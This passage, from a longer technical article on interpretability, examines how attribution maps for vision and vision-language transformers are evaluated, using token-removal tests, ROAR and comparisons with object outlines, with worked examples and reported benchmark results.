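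The researchers also ran a removal test on the smallest model. They deleted the parts of the recording that each map ranked highest and measured how quickly the transcription got worse. Cross-attention scored 41.2, where higher is better. The SPES map scored 52.9 when reduced to one value per moment and 91.3 with its full detail in time and frequency. Most of the gap between cross-attention and the full SPES map therefore comes from frequency detail, which a map with one score per moment cannot show.

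Computing the full maps with SPES took about 27 hours on one graphics processor for the smallest model and six to eight days for the largest, while cross-attention is available as soon as the model has run. For timestamps, which don't require frequency information, Papi and colleagues suggest averaging the cross-attention weights over heads and layers instead of relying on a single head, as many tools do.

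## Testing a map by removing tokens

If a map ranks tokens correctly, removing the highest-scoring tokens should quickly ruin the model's answers, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should make little difference. Chefer and colleagues call the first test positive perturbation and the second negative perturbation. Other researchers call the two removal orders "most relevant first" and "least relevant first", as in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Some call positive perturbation of images "pixel flipping".

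### From a curve to a score

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly with the whole image and 20% with no image. We remove the image tokens a quarter at a time and measure the accuracy after each step.

| Share of image tokens removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most relevant first | 80 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy, least relevant first | 80 | 76 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

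The area under the curve (AUC) turns each row into one number. For every step, we average the accuracy before and after it and multiply by the step's width, 0.25:

positive AUC = 0.25 × (60 + 35 + 25 + 20) = 35,
negative AUC = 0.25 × (78 + 73 + 60 + 35) = 61.5.

A good map has a low positive AUC and a high negative AUC. The two curves start and end at the same points, because removing no tokens or all of them has the same effect in either order. No map could reduce the positive AUC to zero here, since the model still answers 20% of the questions without the image.

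Subtracting the positive AUC from the negative one gives 26.5. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) uses this difference, called Symmetric Relevance Gain, because with either removal order alone, the ranking of maps is inconsistent across methods of hiding pixels. A random removal order has an average difference of zero, since reversing it gives another random order. Chefer and colleagues report only the two scores separately, so the differences in the tables below are calculated from their results.

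### Photographs and questions

For photographs, Chefer and colleagues used the vision transformer ViT-Base and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which span 1,000 classes. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct. A patch stays in the sequence as a token even if all its pixels are masked. The method interpolates patch scores to get pixel scores, so a mask can cover only part of a patch.

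For text and images, they drew 10,000 random samples from the validation set of VQA, a standard test in which models answer questions about photographs. They computed maps for LXMERT and VisualBERT, then removed either image tokens or text tokens and left the other input intact. Huang and colleagues, who later copied the procedure, list the steps as 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the tokens. LXMERT uses 36 image regions, so the 5% step removes one or two.

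### Results for the vision transformer

The table gives the scores for maps of the model's predicted class. Raw attention, partial LRP and Grad-CAM use only the last attention layer. Partial LRP weights the heads by their LRP relevance, and Grad-CAM, a method designed for convolutional networks, weights them by gradients. "Full LRP" applies the usual positive-only rule all the way to the input.

| Map | Negative AUC (higher is better) | Positive AUC (lower is better) | Difference |
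|---|---|---|---|
| Full LRP | 43.49 | 41.94 | 1.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 7.46 |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 21.56 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 | 30.85 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 33.05 |
| Transformer attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 | 37.13 |
| Relevancy matrices | 54.61 | 17.32 | 37.29 |

Full LRP does little better than a random ranking. Rollout does surprisingly well for a method that ignores the class, probably because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map of that object works for whatever class the model predicts.

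Chefer and colleagues repeated the test with maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one. The difference rose to 39.00 for Transformer attribution and 38.95 for the relevancy matrices, while the LRP scores barely changed. They take the gain as evidence that their maps depend on the class. But part of the gain may come from using the correct label, which the model is not given. When the model is wrong, removing patches that do not support the correct label may correct its answer.

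In separate tests of the parts of Transformer attribution, using only the last layer reduced the difference from 37.13 to 34.42, and replacing the gradients with attention weights reduced it to 34.65. A map from a single layer near the input scored only 10.09. Most of the method's success on this test therefore comes from how it scores the last layer, and multiplying the layers together adds less than three points.

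### Results for LXMERT

| Map | Image: negative | Image: positive | Image: difference | Text: negative | Text: positive | Text: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevancy matrices | 63.24 | 51.10 | 12.14 | 48.70 | 21.61 | 27.09 |
| Relevancy matrices with LRP | 62.41 | 51.10 | 11.31 | 48.25 | 21.68 | 26.57 |
| Transformer attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 8.71 | 48.24 | 21.68 | 26.56 |
| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 8.08 | 45.15 | 24.22 | 20.93 |
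| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 7.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 | 5.76 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 1.41 | 32.05 | 39.29 | −7.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 59.21 | 0.87 | 37.99 | 34.14 | 3.85 |

All the image scores lie between 51 and 64, because LXMERT can answer many questions without seeing the picture. Within that narrow range, the relevancy matrices have a clear lead. The version in the second row uses the same LRP scores as Transformer attribution, but it tracks content through all the co-attention layers instead of using only the last one. This raises the difference from 8.71 to 11.31. Replacing LRP with attention weights adds another 0.83, so about three quarters of the improvement on images comes from tracking co-attention.

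On text, the top three rows have nearly equal scores. Transformer attribution and the LRP version of the relevancy matrices differ there only in Eq. 11, which accounts for text content that returns to the text through the image. Their scores are within 0.01 of each other, so this route hardly affects the ranking of the words.

Rollout ranks the words backwards. Removing its lowest-scoring words first reduces accuracy faster than removing its highest-scoring words first. Rollout came third on ViT, so a method's good result on one architecture is weak evidence that it will work well on another.

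Chefer and colleagues show curves for VisualBERT without scores. They describe the relevancy matrices as performing very similarly to Transformer attribution overall and clearly better in the tests that remove text.

### What the scores say about LRP

These results support the decision to drop LRP. On LXMERT, the version with LRP ties the simpler version on one measure and does slightly worse on the other three. On ViT, each version does better on one measure, and the difference between negative and positive AUC is almost the same for both. If LRP added important information to the ranking, the version with LRP should have done clearly better on at least one of the two models.

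However, the gaps are too small to show that LRP does harm. Chefer and colleagues give no error estimates. The standard error of an accuracy is at most about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 samples and 0.2 with 50,000, although comparing methods on the same samples reduces the error of the difference.

The tests also cover LRP only as Transformer attribution uses it, so they do not rule out the later LRP rules that pass relevance through every operation. Researchers have compared those rules with leave-one-out scores. Removal tests depend only on how the scores rank the tokens, so they cannot show whether LRP makes the size or sign of a score more accurate.

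### A closer look at the LXMERT ablations

Chefer and colleagues tested three reduced versions of the relevancy-matrix method on LXMERT. One omits the normalisation in Eqs. 8 and 9, and another omits both self-attention factors from Eq. 10. The third, without aggregation, replaces the old matrix at each update instead of adding to it. Eq. 6, for example, becomes R ← ĀR.

| Version | Image: negative | Image: positive | Text: negative | Text: positive |
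|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| No normalisation | 62.49 | 50.60 | 48.64 | 21.59 |
| No self-attention factors in Eq. 10 | 62.18 | 50.57 | 48.64 | 21.59 |
| No aggregation | 60.41 | 60.40 | 41.72 | 41.72 |

The first two changes worsen the negative image score but improve the positive one. Removing normalisation, for example, lowers the positive AUC, where lower is better, from 51.10 to 50.60. The full method is therefore better at identifying regions that do not matter and slightly worse at ranking the most important ones first. With both orders taken together, it leads the version without normalisation by only 0.25 and the version without the self-attention factors by 0.53.

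Chefer and colleagues call these effects mild. They suggest this is because LXMERT receives only 36 regions, which the object detector has already filtered to remove near-duplicates, and the top region is usually the same in all versions. For LXMERT, the removal tests therefore give little reason to prefer Eq. 10 to simpler rules, including one without the transposed factor.

In the last row, removing tokens from either end of the ranking gives practically the same score, which suggests that the map contains no information about how to rank them. This is an inference, since the paper does not comment on the result. It may be because, without the identity matrix and the earlier results, the method multiplies small numbers at every step until the scores vanish.

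If we take this row as the level for an uninformative map, several baselines look weak. In the negative image test, rollout and Grad-CAM fall below the uninformative level of 60.41, while partial LRP, raw attention and Transformer attribution exceed it by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The full relevancy-matrix method exceeds it by 2.8 points. In the negative text test, raw attention, Grad-CAM and rollout fall below the uninformative level of 41.72. On the positive tests, every baseline beats the uninformative level, so even weak maps place some important tokens near the top.

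But random removal would probably score below this level. Suppose each token adds a fixed amount to the accuracy, whatever other tokens are present. The positive and negative tests remove tokens in opposite orders, so the average of a map's two AUC scores would be the same for every map and would equal the expected score of a random order. For the seven maps in the LXMERT table, the text averages do lie close together, between 34.7 and 36.1, and the score of 41.72 is well above them. The image averages run from 56.8 to 59.6, also below the score of 60.4.

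Most likely, all tokens had equal scores, and the program broke the ties the same way in both tests, for example by position in the sequence. The row would then reflect one fixed order that happens to do less damage than a random one. Repeating the test with randomly ordered tokens would give a more reliable baseline.

### From a test score to faithfulness

A good score shows that removing tokens in the map's order changes the accuracy as expected. To conclude from this that the map reflects what the model used on the original input, we need four premises:

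1. Removing a token deletes that token's information and does nothing else.
2. The model still behaves normally on the damaged input.
3. Redundancy does not hide importance: if the model used a token, removing it affects the answer even when other tokens carry the same information.
4. We can test the ranking of one modality while the other stays intact.

### Masks add information and removal shifts attention

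A black patch has edges and a shape, which can affect the model's output. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) masked parts of a photograph of a flatworm and gave it to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Depending on which parts they masked, the network classified the photograph as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. They call such errors missingness bias. Blurring the patches instead reduces the bias but leaves some of the information that the test is supposed to remove.

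The best reply is that transformers do not need masks. A convolutional network requires a complete image, whereas a transformer accepts any number of tokens, so we can delete a patch from the sequence without changing the others' positions. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small vision transformer still recognised a flatworm or gave a related answer such as "sea slug". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also deletes tokens for this reason, and even claims that this causes no missingness bias.

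That claim is too strong, because deleting an attention sink shifts its attention weight to the other tokens and can multiply their contributions, as in the earlier example. The removal test would then rate the sink as important, although it passed on almost no content. The relevancy matrices track the flow of content, so they could fail the test on such a token even if they described that flow correctly.

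Researchers can check how much the method of removal matters by trying more than one. *AnswerMap* (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a current vision-language model, on questions about text in photographs. It removed the eighth of the image that the relevancy matrices scored highest. The choice of fill made little difference in this test, since 36.8% of the correct answers changed with a grey fill and 36.5% with a blur.

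### Damaged inputs are unfamiliar

Models are trained on complete images and sentences. If accuracy falls after we remove half of an image, the removed half may have contained important information, or the model may do poorly because its training data didn't include such images.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network could not use it.

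**Retraining.** ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the highest-scoring pixels from all training and test images, then trains new networks on the result. A good map leaves the new networks with low accuracy. A test of the idea used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and a ranking that put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though only uninformative features had been removed. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features (75%) were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

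Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it tests a different model from the one the map explains. The new model may also learn from the mask. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels give it extra clues.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that ROAR can give a better score to a map that contains no information about the model than to an accurate one. Suppose an input consists of two coin flips, and the correct label is the result of the first. Some models use the first flip and others the second, and an accurate map marks the one that each model used. When that is the second flip, removing it leaves the label readable from the first. A map that always marks the first flip, regardless of which one the model used, gets a better ROAR score because removing that flip always removes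 the label.

A similar effect appeared on real images. Smoothing a map cannot add information about the model, yet two simple smoothing filters improved the ROAR score, one in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. A variant called ROAD, designed to reduce such distortions, had the same problem. The reason seems to be the shape of the mask. Networks trained on bird photographs with half the pixels removed reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle.

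ROAR therefore tests instead whether the removed pixels contained information that any model would need. The maps in the ViT table all start from the same grid of patches, which limits the advantage one method could gain from larger blocks, but some may still have their high scores closer together than others.

Vision transformers may not need retraining before being tested with deleted tokens. Jain and colleagues trained new versions of both networks on images with half the patches missing. The new convolutional network behaved very differently from the original, while the new transformer, which had its tokens deleted rather than masked, behaved almost the same.

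They also removed the patches with the highest scores in each of several maps, including random ones. On ResNet-50, the predictions changed at about the same rate whichever map was used, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On the vision transformer, the map made for that model clearly did best.

This is the strongest defence of removal tests for transformers, but it applies only partly to the ViT scores above, because Chefer and colleagues masked pixels rather than deleting tokens. In a direct comparison, Jain and colleagues found that masking the input biased a vision transformer less than it biased ResNet-50, but more than deleting tokens did. Repeating the ViT test with deleted tokens would be easy and would avoid most of this bias.

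**Correcting the output.** Masking can still cause serious errors in vision transformers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes one trained on brain scans that correctly recognised a tumour. Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs. To correct it, they leave the model unchanged and add a small linear step to its output scores z:

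z′ = Wz + b.

They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the full input. A separate correction for each level of masking works better than a single one, and would suit a removal curve well. In their experiments on medical data, this was often as good as retraining. The correction could make removal tests fairer. Because it uses only the output scores, it can counter a general drift towards "healthy" but cannot restore evidence that the model failed to process.

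Removing tokens in both orders and subtracting the positive AUC from the negative AUC gives some protection against the effect of unfamiliar inputs, without any change to the model. Suppose the unfamiliar input lowers accuracy by 10 points at 25%, 50% and 75% removal in both rows of the worked example. The positive AUC falls from 35 to 27.5 and the negative AUC from 61.5 to 54, so the difference is still 26.5. The map would seem to have improved if judged by the positive AUC alone.

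The protection is incomplete because the damage cancels only if it is equal in both orders. If the high-scoring patches form one block and the low-scoring ones are scattered, the masks have different shapes and may do unequal damage.

A related problem occurs when a map finds pixels that are unusually disruptive to remove. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a Swiss mountain dog. Removing the 10% of pixels that one gradient method scored highest, and filling the gaps from their surroundings, destroyed most of the class score, even though the picture looked almost unchanged to a person. The map did find pixels that influence the model, but the result may reflect the network's fragility more than how it recognised the dog.

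**Using the sizes of the scores.** AUC and the difference depend only on the order of the scores, so replacing 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with 0.9, 0.89 and 0.1 would change neither. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) proposes SaCo, a measure that also uses their sizes. It divides the pixels into equal groups by score and checks, for every pair of groups, whether the one with the higher total also has the larger effect on the prediction. The result lies between −1 and 1. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary of that study, gradient-weighted attention combined across layers scored highest, but no method was more than moderately faithful, and plain LRP was close to random. These results agree with the ViT table.

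### Redundant tokens hide each other

Suppose an image has two buses and the question is "Is there a bus?" Removing either bus doesn't change the answer, because the other is still there. Occlusion, which hides one part of the image at a time, would therefore give both buses a score near zero. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) traces flaws of this kind to an assumption that the input features act separately.

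Removing tokens cumulatively solves part of the problem. If a map puts both buses at the top, accuracy falls as soon as the second one is removed. But suppose the model used only the left bus, and the map correctly gives the right bus a low score. Once the left bus is gone, the model may switch to the right one and still answer "yes". Accuracy then stays high, so the map gets a poor score even though it describes the original computation correctly.

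Retraining makes this worse, because a new model can learn to rely on whatever remains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR may show no decline until every copy of a piece of information is removed. They recommend measuring at many removal levels and looking for sudden drops.

*AnswerMap* takes another approach and makes its maps by testing whether a part of the image is sufficient by itself. It cuts the image into horizontal and vertical strips, asks the model whether each strip alone contains what the question is about, and multiplies the results for rows and columns. The second bus can no longer make the first seem unimportant unless both are in the same strip.

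The table shows how often a correct answer changed when the eighth of the image ranked highest in each map was removed. All results are for Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about text in photographs, with the removed parts filled in grey.

| Map | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% |
| Relevancy matrices | 36.8% |
| Raw attention, best layer | 18.8% |
| Rollout | 9.5% |
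| Random region | 8.2% |

The relevancy matrices again do much better than raw attention and rollout, this time on a model four years newer than the method. They do worse than the two methods that probe the model with altered images. Occlusion has an advantage because it makes its map with nearly the same operation that the test uses. It still does worse than *AnswerMap*, perhaps because redundancy hides some important regions from it.

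Tokens can also depend on each other in the opposite way. Suppose one input contains a signal plus noise, and a second contains only the noise. A model can subtract the second from the first, so removing the second makes its answers worse, even though that input alone is unrelated to the correct answer. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that pixel flipping counts such an input as important and treats this as a flaw. But the test is right if the goal is to find what the model used, because the model did use the second input.

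### The other input stays intact

When Chefer and colleagues remove image regions, LXMERT still receives the whole question. It may answer "What colour is the banana?" with "yellow" whether or not the banana is still in the image. For such questions the curve is flat however good the map is. LXMERT can probably answer less often when the question's words are removed instead, since an image alone seldom reveals what someone is asking.

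These flat curves bring all the image scores closer together but don't favour any particular map, so the ranking in the LXMERT table can still be informative despite the small gaps. A more sensitive test would keep only the questions that the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. Retraining would be a poor remedy, because training on damaged images could make the model rely more on the question.

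Testing the image and the text separately also leaves the balance between them untested. Multiplying all the image scores in a map by ten would attribute far more of the answer to the image, but it would not change the order of the regions, the order of the words, or any score in the LXMERT table. Good results on both tests therefore do not show that a region mattered more than a word.

To test that, we would have to rank words and regions in a single list and remove them from it. VisualBERT is the natural model to start with, because its map is one row of one matrix, with all the scores on the same scale.

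## Testing a map against object outlines and human annotations

Removal tests have to damage the input. The other common way to judge a map is to compare it with marks that people made on the intact input, such as the outline of an object in a photograph or the sentences that justify a film rating. This avoids giving the model unfamiliar inputs, but it assumes that a good explanation covers what a person would mark.

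### From a heatmap to a mask

A heatmap has a score for every pixel, while an outline only separates the object from the background. To compare them, we choose a threshold and keep the pixels that score above it. Chefer and colleagues used the mean score as the threshold in 2020. In 2021 they used Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that makes the scores as similar as possible within the kept pixels and within the discarded ones.

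Take an image of eight patches, three of which show a cat.

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the cat | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The mean score is 0.3, so the mask consists of patches 1, 2 and 4. Otsu's method gives the same mask here.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the mask classifies correctly. The mask misclassifies patches 3 and 4 and classifies the other six correctly, so its pixel accuracy is 75%.

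Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the mask and the object share by the total area they cover together. Here the mask and the object share two patches and together cover four, so the IoU is 50%. Mean IoU also counts the background as a class, as *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) explains. The background's IoU is 4/6, or 67%, so the mean is 58%. Researchers also use IoU to score the map of a single generated word.

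Average precision needs no threshold. We go down the ranking and, at each patch that shows the cat, calculate the share of patches so far that show it. The cat's patches are in first, second and fourth place, so the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and their average is 92%.

Even a random mask scores well above zero on pixel accuracy and mean IoU. A mask that marks a random half of the pixels has a pixel accuracy of 50%, and its mean IoU is 31% to 33% if the object fills between a fifth and a half of the image.

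### Results on ImageNet-Segmentation

ImageNet-Segmentation is a set of 4,276 ImageNet photographs from 445 categories with outlined objects. Chefer and colleagues used it to compare maps for ViT-Base.

| Map | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
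| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Transformer attribution | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Full LRP scores close to a random mask, as it did in the removal test. Among the mid-scoring maps, partial LRP beats rollout by 2.5 points in mean IoU but has slightly lower average precision, so its advantage depends on the threshold.

The 2021 paper did not repeat this test with the relevancy matrices. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) did, and reported a mean IoU of 58.3% on ViT-Base, 3.6 points below Transformer attribution. The two papers may have used different trained versions of the model, so the gap may not be due to the methods alone. Still, the result slightly weakens the case for dropping LRP, because that case rests on removal tests in which the two methods tied.

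The ablation of Transformer attribution covers both kinds of test.

| Version | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | Mean IoU | Positive AUC | Negative AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention weights instead of gradients | 77.66 | 85.66 | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Last layer only | 78.32 | 85.25 | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| One layer near the input only | 60.30 | 73.63 | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 |

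The full method scores best on all five measures, and the early-layer version scores worst. Leaving out either the gradients or the earlier layers lowers mean IoU by about two points. Even the last-layer version beats partial LRP, which uses the same layer but doesn't multiply by gradients.

### Film reviews with marked passages

For text, Chefer and colleagues used the film reviews in ERASER, a collection of language tasks in which people have marked the passages that support the correct answer. They trained BERT on 1,600 reviews to classify them as positive or negative, then made maps for the correct label on 200 others. They compared the 10 highest-scoring tokens in each map with the marked passages, then the top 20, and so on up to 80.

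The measure was token F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen tokens that people marked) with recall (the share of marked tokens that the map chose):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose people marked 40 tokens and 15 of a map's top 20 are among them. Precision is 75%, recall is 37.5% and F1 is 50%. If only the top 10 tokens were selected, even a perfect choice would have an F1 of 40%, because recall could not exceed 25%. This helps explain why every method's score rose as more tokens were selected. Transformer attribution did better than the other methods throughout, though the paper shows this only as curves.

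The annotators were asked to mark complete sentences, which often contain evidence for both labels. For example, a negative review might include the sentence "A dull plot wastes a brilliant cast". A map for the negative label should highlight "dull" and "wastes". If it also highlights "brilliant", its F1 goes up, although the word supports the positive label. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that this helps partial LRP, because it highlights positive and negative words alike, but transformer attribution still did best on the test.

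Human annotations also divide text differently than the model does. A person would mark "joyless" as one word, but BERT splits it into "joy" and "less", and Chefer and colleagues found that the two pieces supported opposite labels.

### Outlines from DETR's heatmaps

The 2021 paper applies the same idea to DETR. The version tested had learned to predict boxes and labels but had never seen an outline. Chefer and colleagues proceeded as follows:

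1. Run DETR on the 5,000 validation images of COCO and keep the object queries whose class probability is above 50%.
2. For each of these queries, take its row of Rᵈᵉ as a heatmap, or the corresponding map from another method.
3. Apply Otsu's method to separate the object from the background.
4. Enlarge the resulting mask to the size of the photograph.
5. Compare the masks with COCO's outlines.

Average precision has a different meaning here because it is computed by ranking whole detections instead of pixels. A mask counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the object's outline reaches a threshold. Average recall is the share of outlined objects that receive a correct mask. COCO averages both measures over a range of IoU thresholds. The first column for each measure covers all objects.

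| Map | Precision: all | Medium | Large | Recall: all | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 8.0 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 11.7 | 21.8 | 10.8 |
| Transformer attribution | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| Relevancy matrices | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 19.3 | 23.9 | 33.2 |
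| DETR's own boxes | 51.8 | 56.3 | 67.6 | 67.4 | 72.8 | 85.1 |

The relevancy matrices have nearly twice the precision of the next best method, and most of their lead comes from large objects. Raw attention finds almost as many medium objects as the relevancy matrices do (21.8% against 23.9%).

#### Conditions of the test

Chefer and colleagues lowered the minimum IoU from COCO's usual 0.5 to 0.2 because the masks depend on the quality of DETR's boxes, heatmaps are not made to be outlines and often fall into separate pieces, and Otsu's method can leave holes in the mask. A mask can reach 0.2 by covering only a fifth of the object and no background, or by covering the whole object plus an area of background four times the object's size. With a stricter threshold, the other methods were only slightly better than chance, while the relevancy matrices were two to three times better. The relevancy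 matrices lead under both settings, but the size of their lead depends on the threshold, and few of the masks would count as good outlines.

The paper also gives no separate results for small objects, on the grounds that DETR's boxes for them are not good enough. Small objects probably still count in the overall score, since it is lower than the scores for both medium and large objects.

Chefer and colleagues point out that the mask and box scores rise together, as a sign that the masks depend on the boxes. The heatmap does not use the predicted box, but a query focused on the wrong part of the image is unlikely to produce a good map of the object.

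#### The DETR ablation

| Version | Precision: all | Medium | Large | Recall: all | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 19.3 | 23.9 | 33.2 |
| No normalisation | 11.7 | 13.9 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 23.9 | 29.2 |
| No self-attention factors in Eq. 10 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| No aggregation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Without the self-attention factors, the method scores 11.5, compared with 7.2 for Transformer attribution. About three quarters of the full method's lead therefore comes from its other parts, mainly from following cross-attention through all six decoder layers instead of only the last. Adding the factors without normalisation raises the score by 0.2 points, and normalising them raises it by another 1.4.

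Chefer and colleagues say all these components are crucial for DETR, although the first two changes had little effect on LXMERT's removal scores. They attribute the difference to LXMERT's small set of filtered regions.

The outline test itself may also contribute to the gain from normalisation. The normalised factors spread relevance from a cell to the cells it has drawn information from. In a large object, many of those cells show other parts of the same object, so spreading fills in the mask. Normalisation raises precision by 3.7 points for large objects but by only 0.5 for medium ones, which fits this explanation. A fuller mask scores higher whether or not DETR's prediction depended on the additional cells. Removing those cells and measuring the change in the class score would show whether it did.

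### Must a good explanation cover the object?

The classifier in the earlier example recognises cows by the grass around them. In an image of eight patches, three show the cow and five show grass. A faithful map gives three of the grass patches scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the cow patches 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and the other two grass patches 0. The mask keeps patches that score above the mean of 0.3, so it contains three grass patches and none of the cow.

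We can now replace this map with the output of a program that outlines the most prominent object in any photograph. The program marks exactly the three patches that show the cow, although it has never had access to the classifier.

| | Faithful map | Object-finding program |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 25% | 100% |
| Mean IoU | 12.5% | 100% |
| Average precision | 38% | 100% |
| Classifier's answer after removal of the top three patches | changes | stays "cow" |

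The map that contains no information about the classifier scores higher on the outline test. The program would get the same perfect score if we replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers.

#### Models that use the background

Both cases occur in practice. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a brain-scan dataset in which tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. If a classifier uses those parts, a faithful map has to highlight them.

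Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf found similar behaviour in vision transformers. One model labelled a bus in the snow as a snowplough, and another labelled a lemon on grass as a golf ball. The researchers used the same relevancy-matrix method to make maps for seven models and compared the maps with the outlines in ImageNet-Segmentation. Mean IoU ranged from 43.6% to 61.6%, and the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy scored lowest. This 18-point range is much larger than the four points that separate the two best methods in the ViT table.

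They then trained the models further on 1,500 outlined photographs, rewarding relevance on the object and penalising it on the background. Mean IoU rose from 58.3% to 65.8% for ViT-Base and from 43.6% to 61.0% for the lowest-scoring model. Average accuracy fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet but rose by 5.0 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings. This gain suggests that the models had relied on backgrounds, so the original maps probably scored lower on the outline test because they correctly showed this reliance.

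However, a model whose maps match the outlines better may not recognize objects better. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf warn that without a loss term to protect the predictions, the maps come to resemble the outlines while accuracy "plummets". The effect was milder in their own ablation, where leaving out that term lowered ViT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet from 81.5% to 77.8% and did not harm the DeiT model they tested.

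#### High scores without the model

Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a map can do well without any information from the model. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box around the object. A random pixel passes in about 60% of the photographs. Rollout on ViT-Base did only slightly better, passing in 64%.

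On Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, Grad-CAM passed the pointing game in every photograph, but only 51% of its total score lay inside the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map. Nishankar and colleagues explain that a compact map centred on the image passes the pointing game almost every time. A bright spot in the middle of every photograph would therefore look like a good explanation by this test.

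*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) checks whether a map depends on the model by randomising the model's weights layer by layer. If the map stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the model learned. This check is useful even alongside removal tests, because a map that does not depend on the model can pass those too if the model happens to use the object the map highlights.

Some researchers nevertheless treat overlap as a measure of faithfulness. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists IoU and the pointing game among the measures of fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that such measures conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and the two cases above support this. Overlap is evidence of faithfulness only if we have other reasons to think the model used the object.

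#### The case for outlines in detection

DETR has to predict where an object begins and ends, which it can hardly do without using pixels on or near the object. If the map for a well-placed box highlights some other area, the map is probably wrong. This test is better evidence of faithfulness for DETR than for an image classifier, which can name a cow without locating it.

This argument has limits. The relevancy matrices explain the class score, but DETR predicts the box in a separate branch. A query might find the edges of a small white object from its pixels but label it a remote control because it lies on a sofa. A faithful map for the label would then include the sofa. Xiang and colleagues note that even a query matched to the right object may attend to irrelevant background. Locating an object also doesn't require all of it. The edges of a cat's box depend on the tips of its ears, paws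 and tail, and a map of those parts alone would have a low IoU.

In 2020, Chefer and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether a map should contain all the object's pixels, which makes it more useful for later tasks and more pleasing to people, or only the few places that cause the label to score highest. They did not choose between the two and aimed instead for good results on the field's accepted benchmarks.

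### When the two kinds of test disagree

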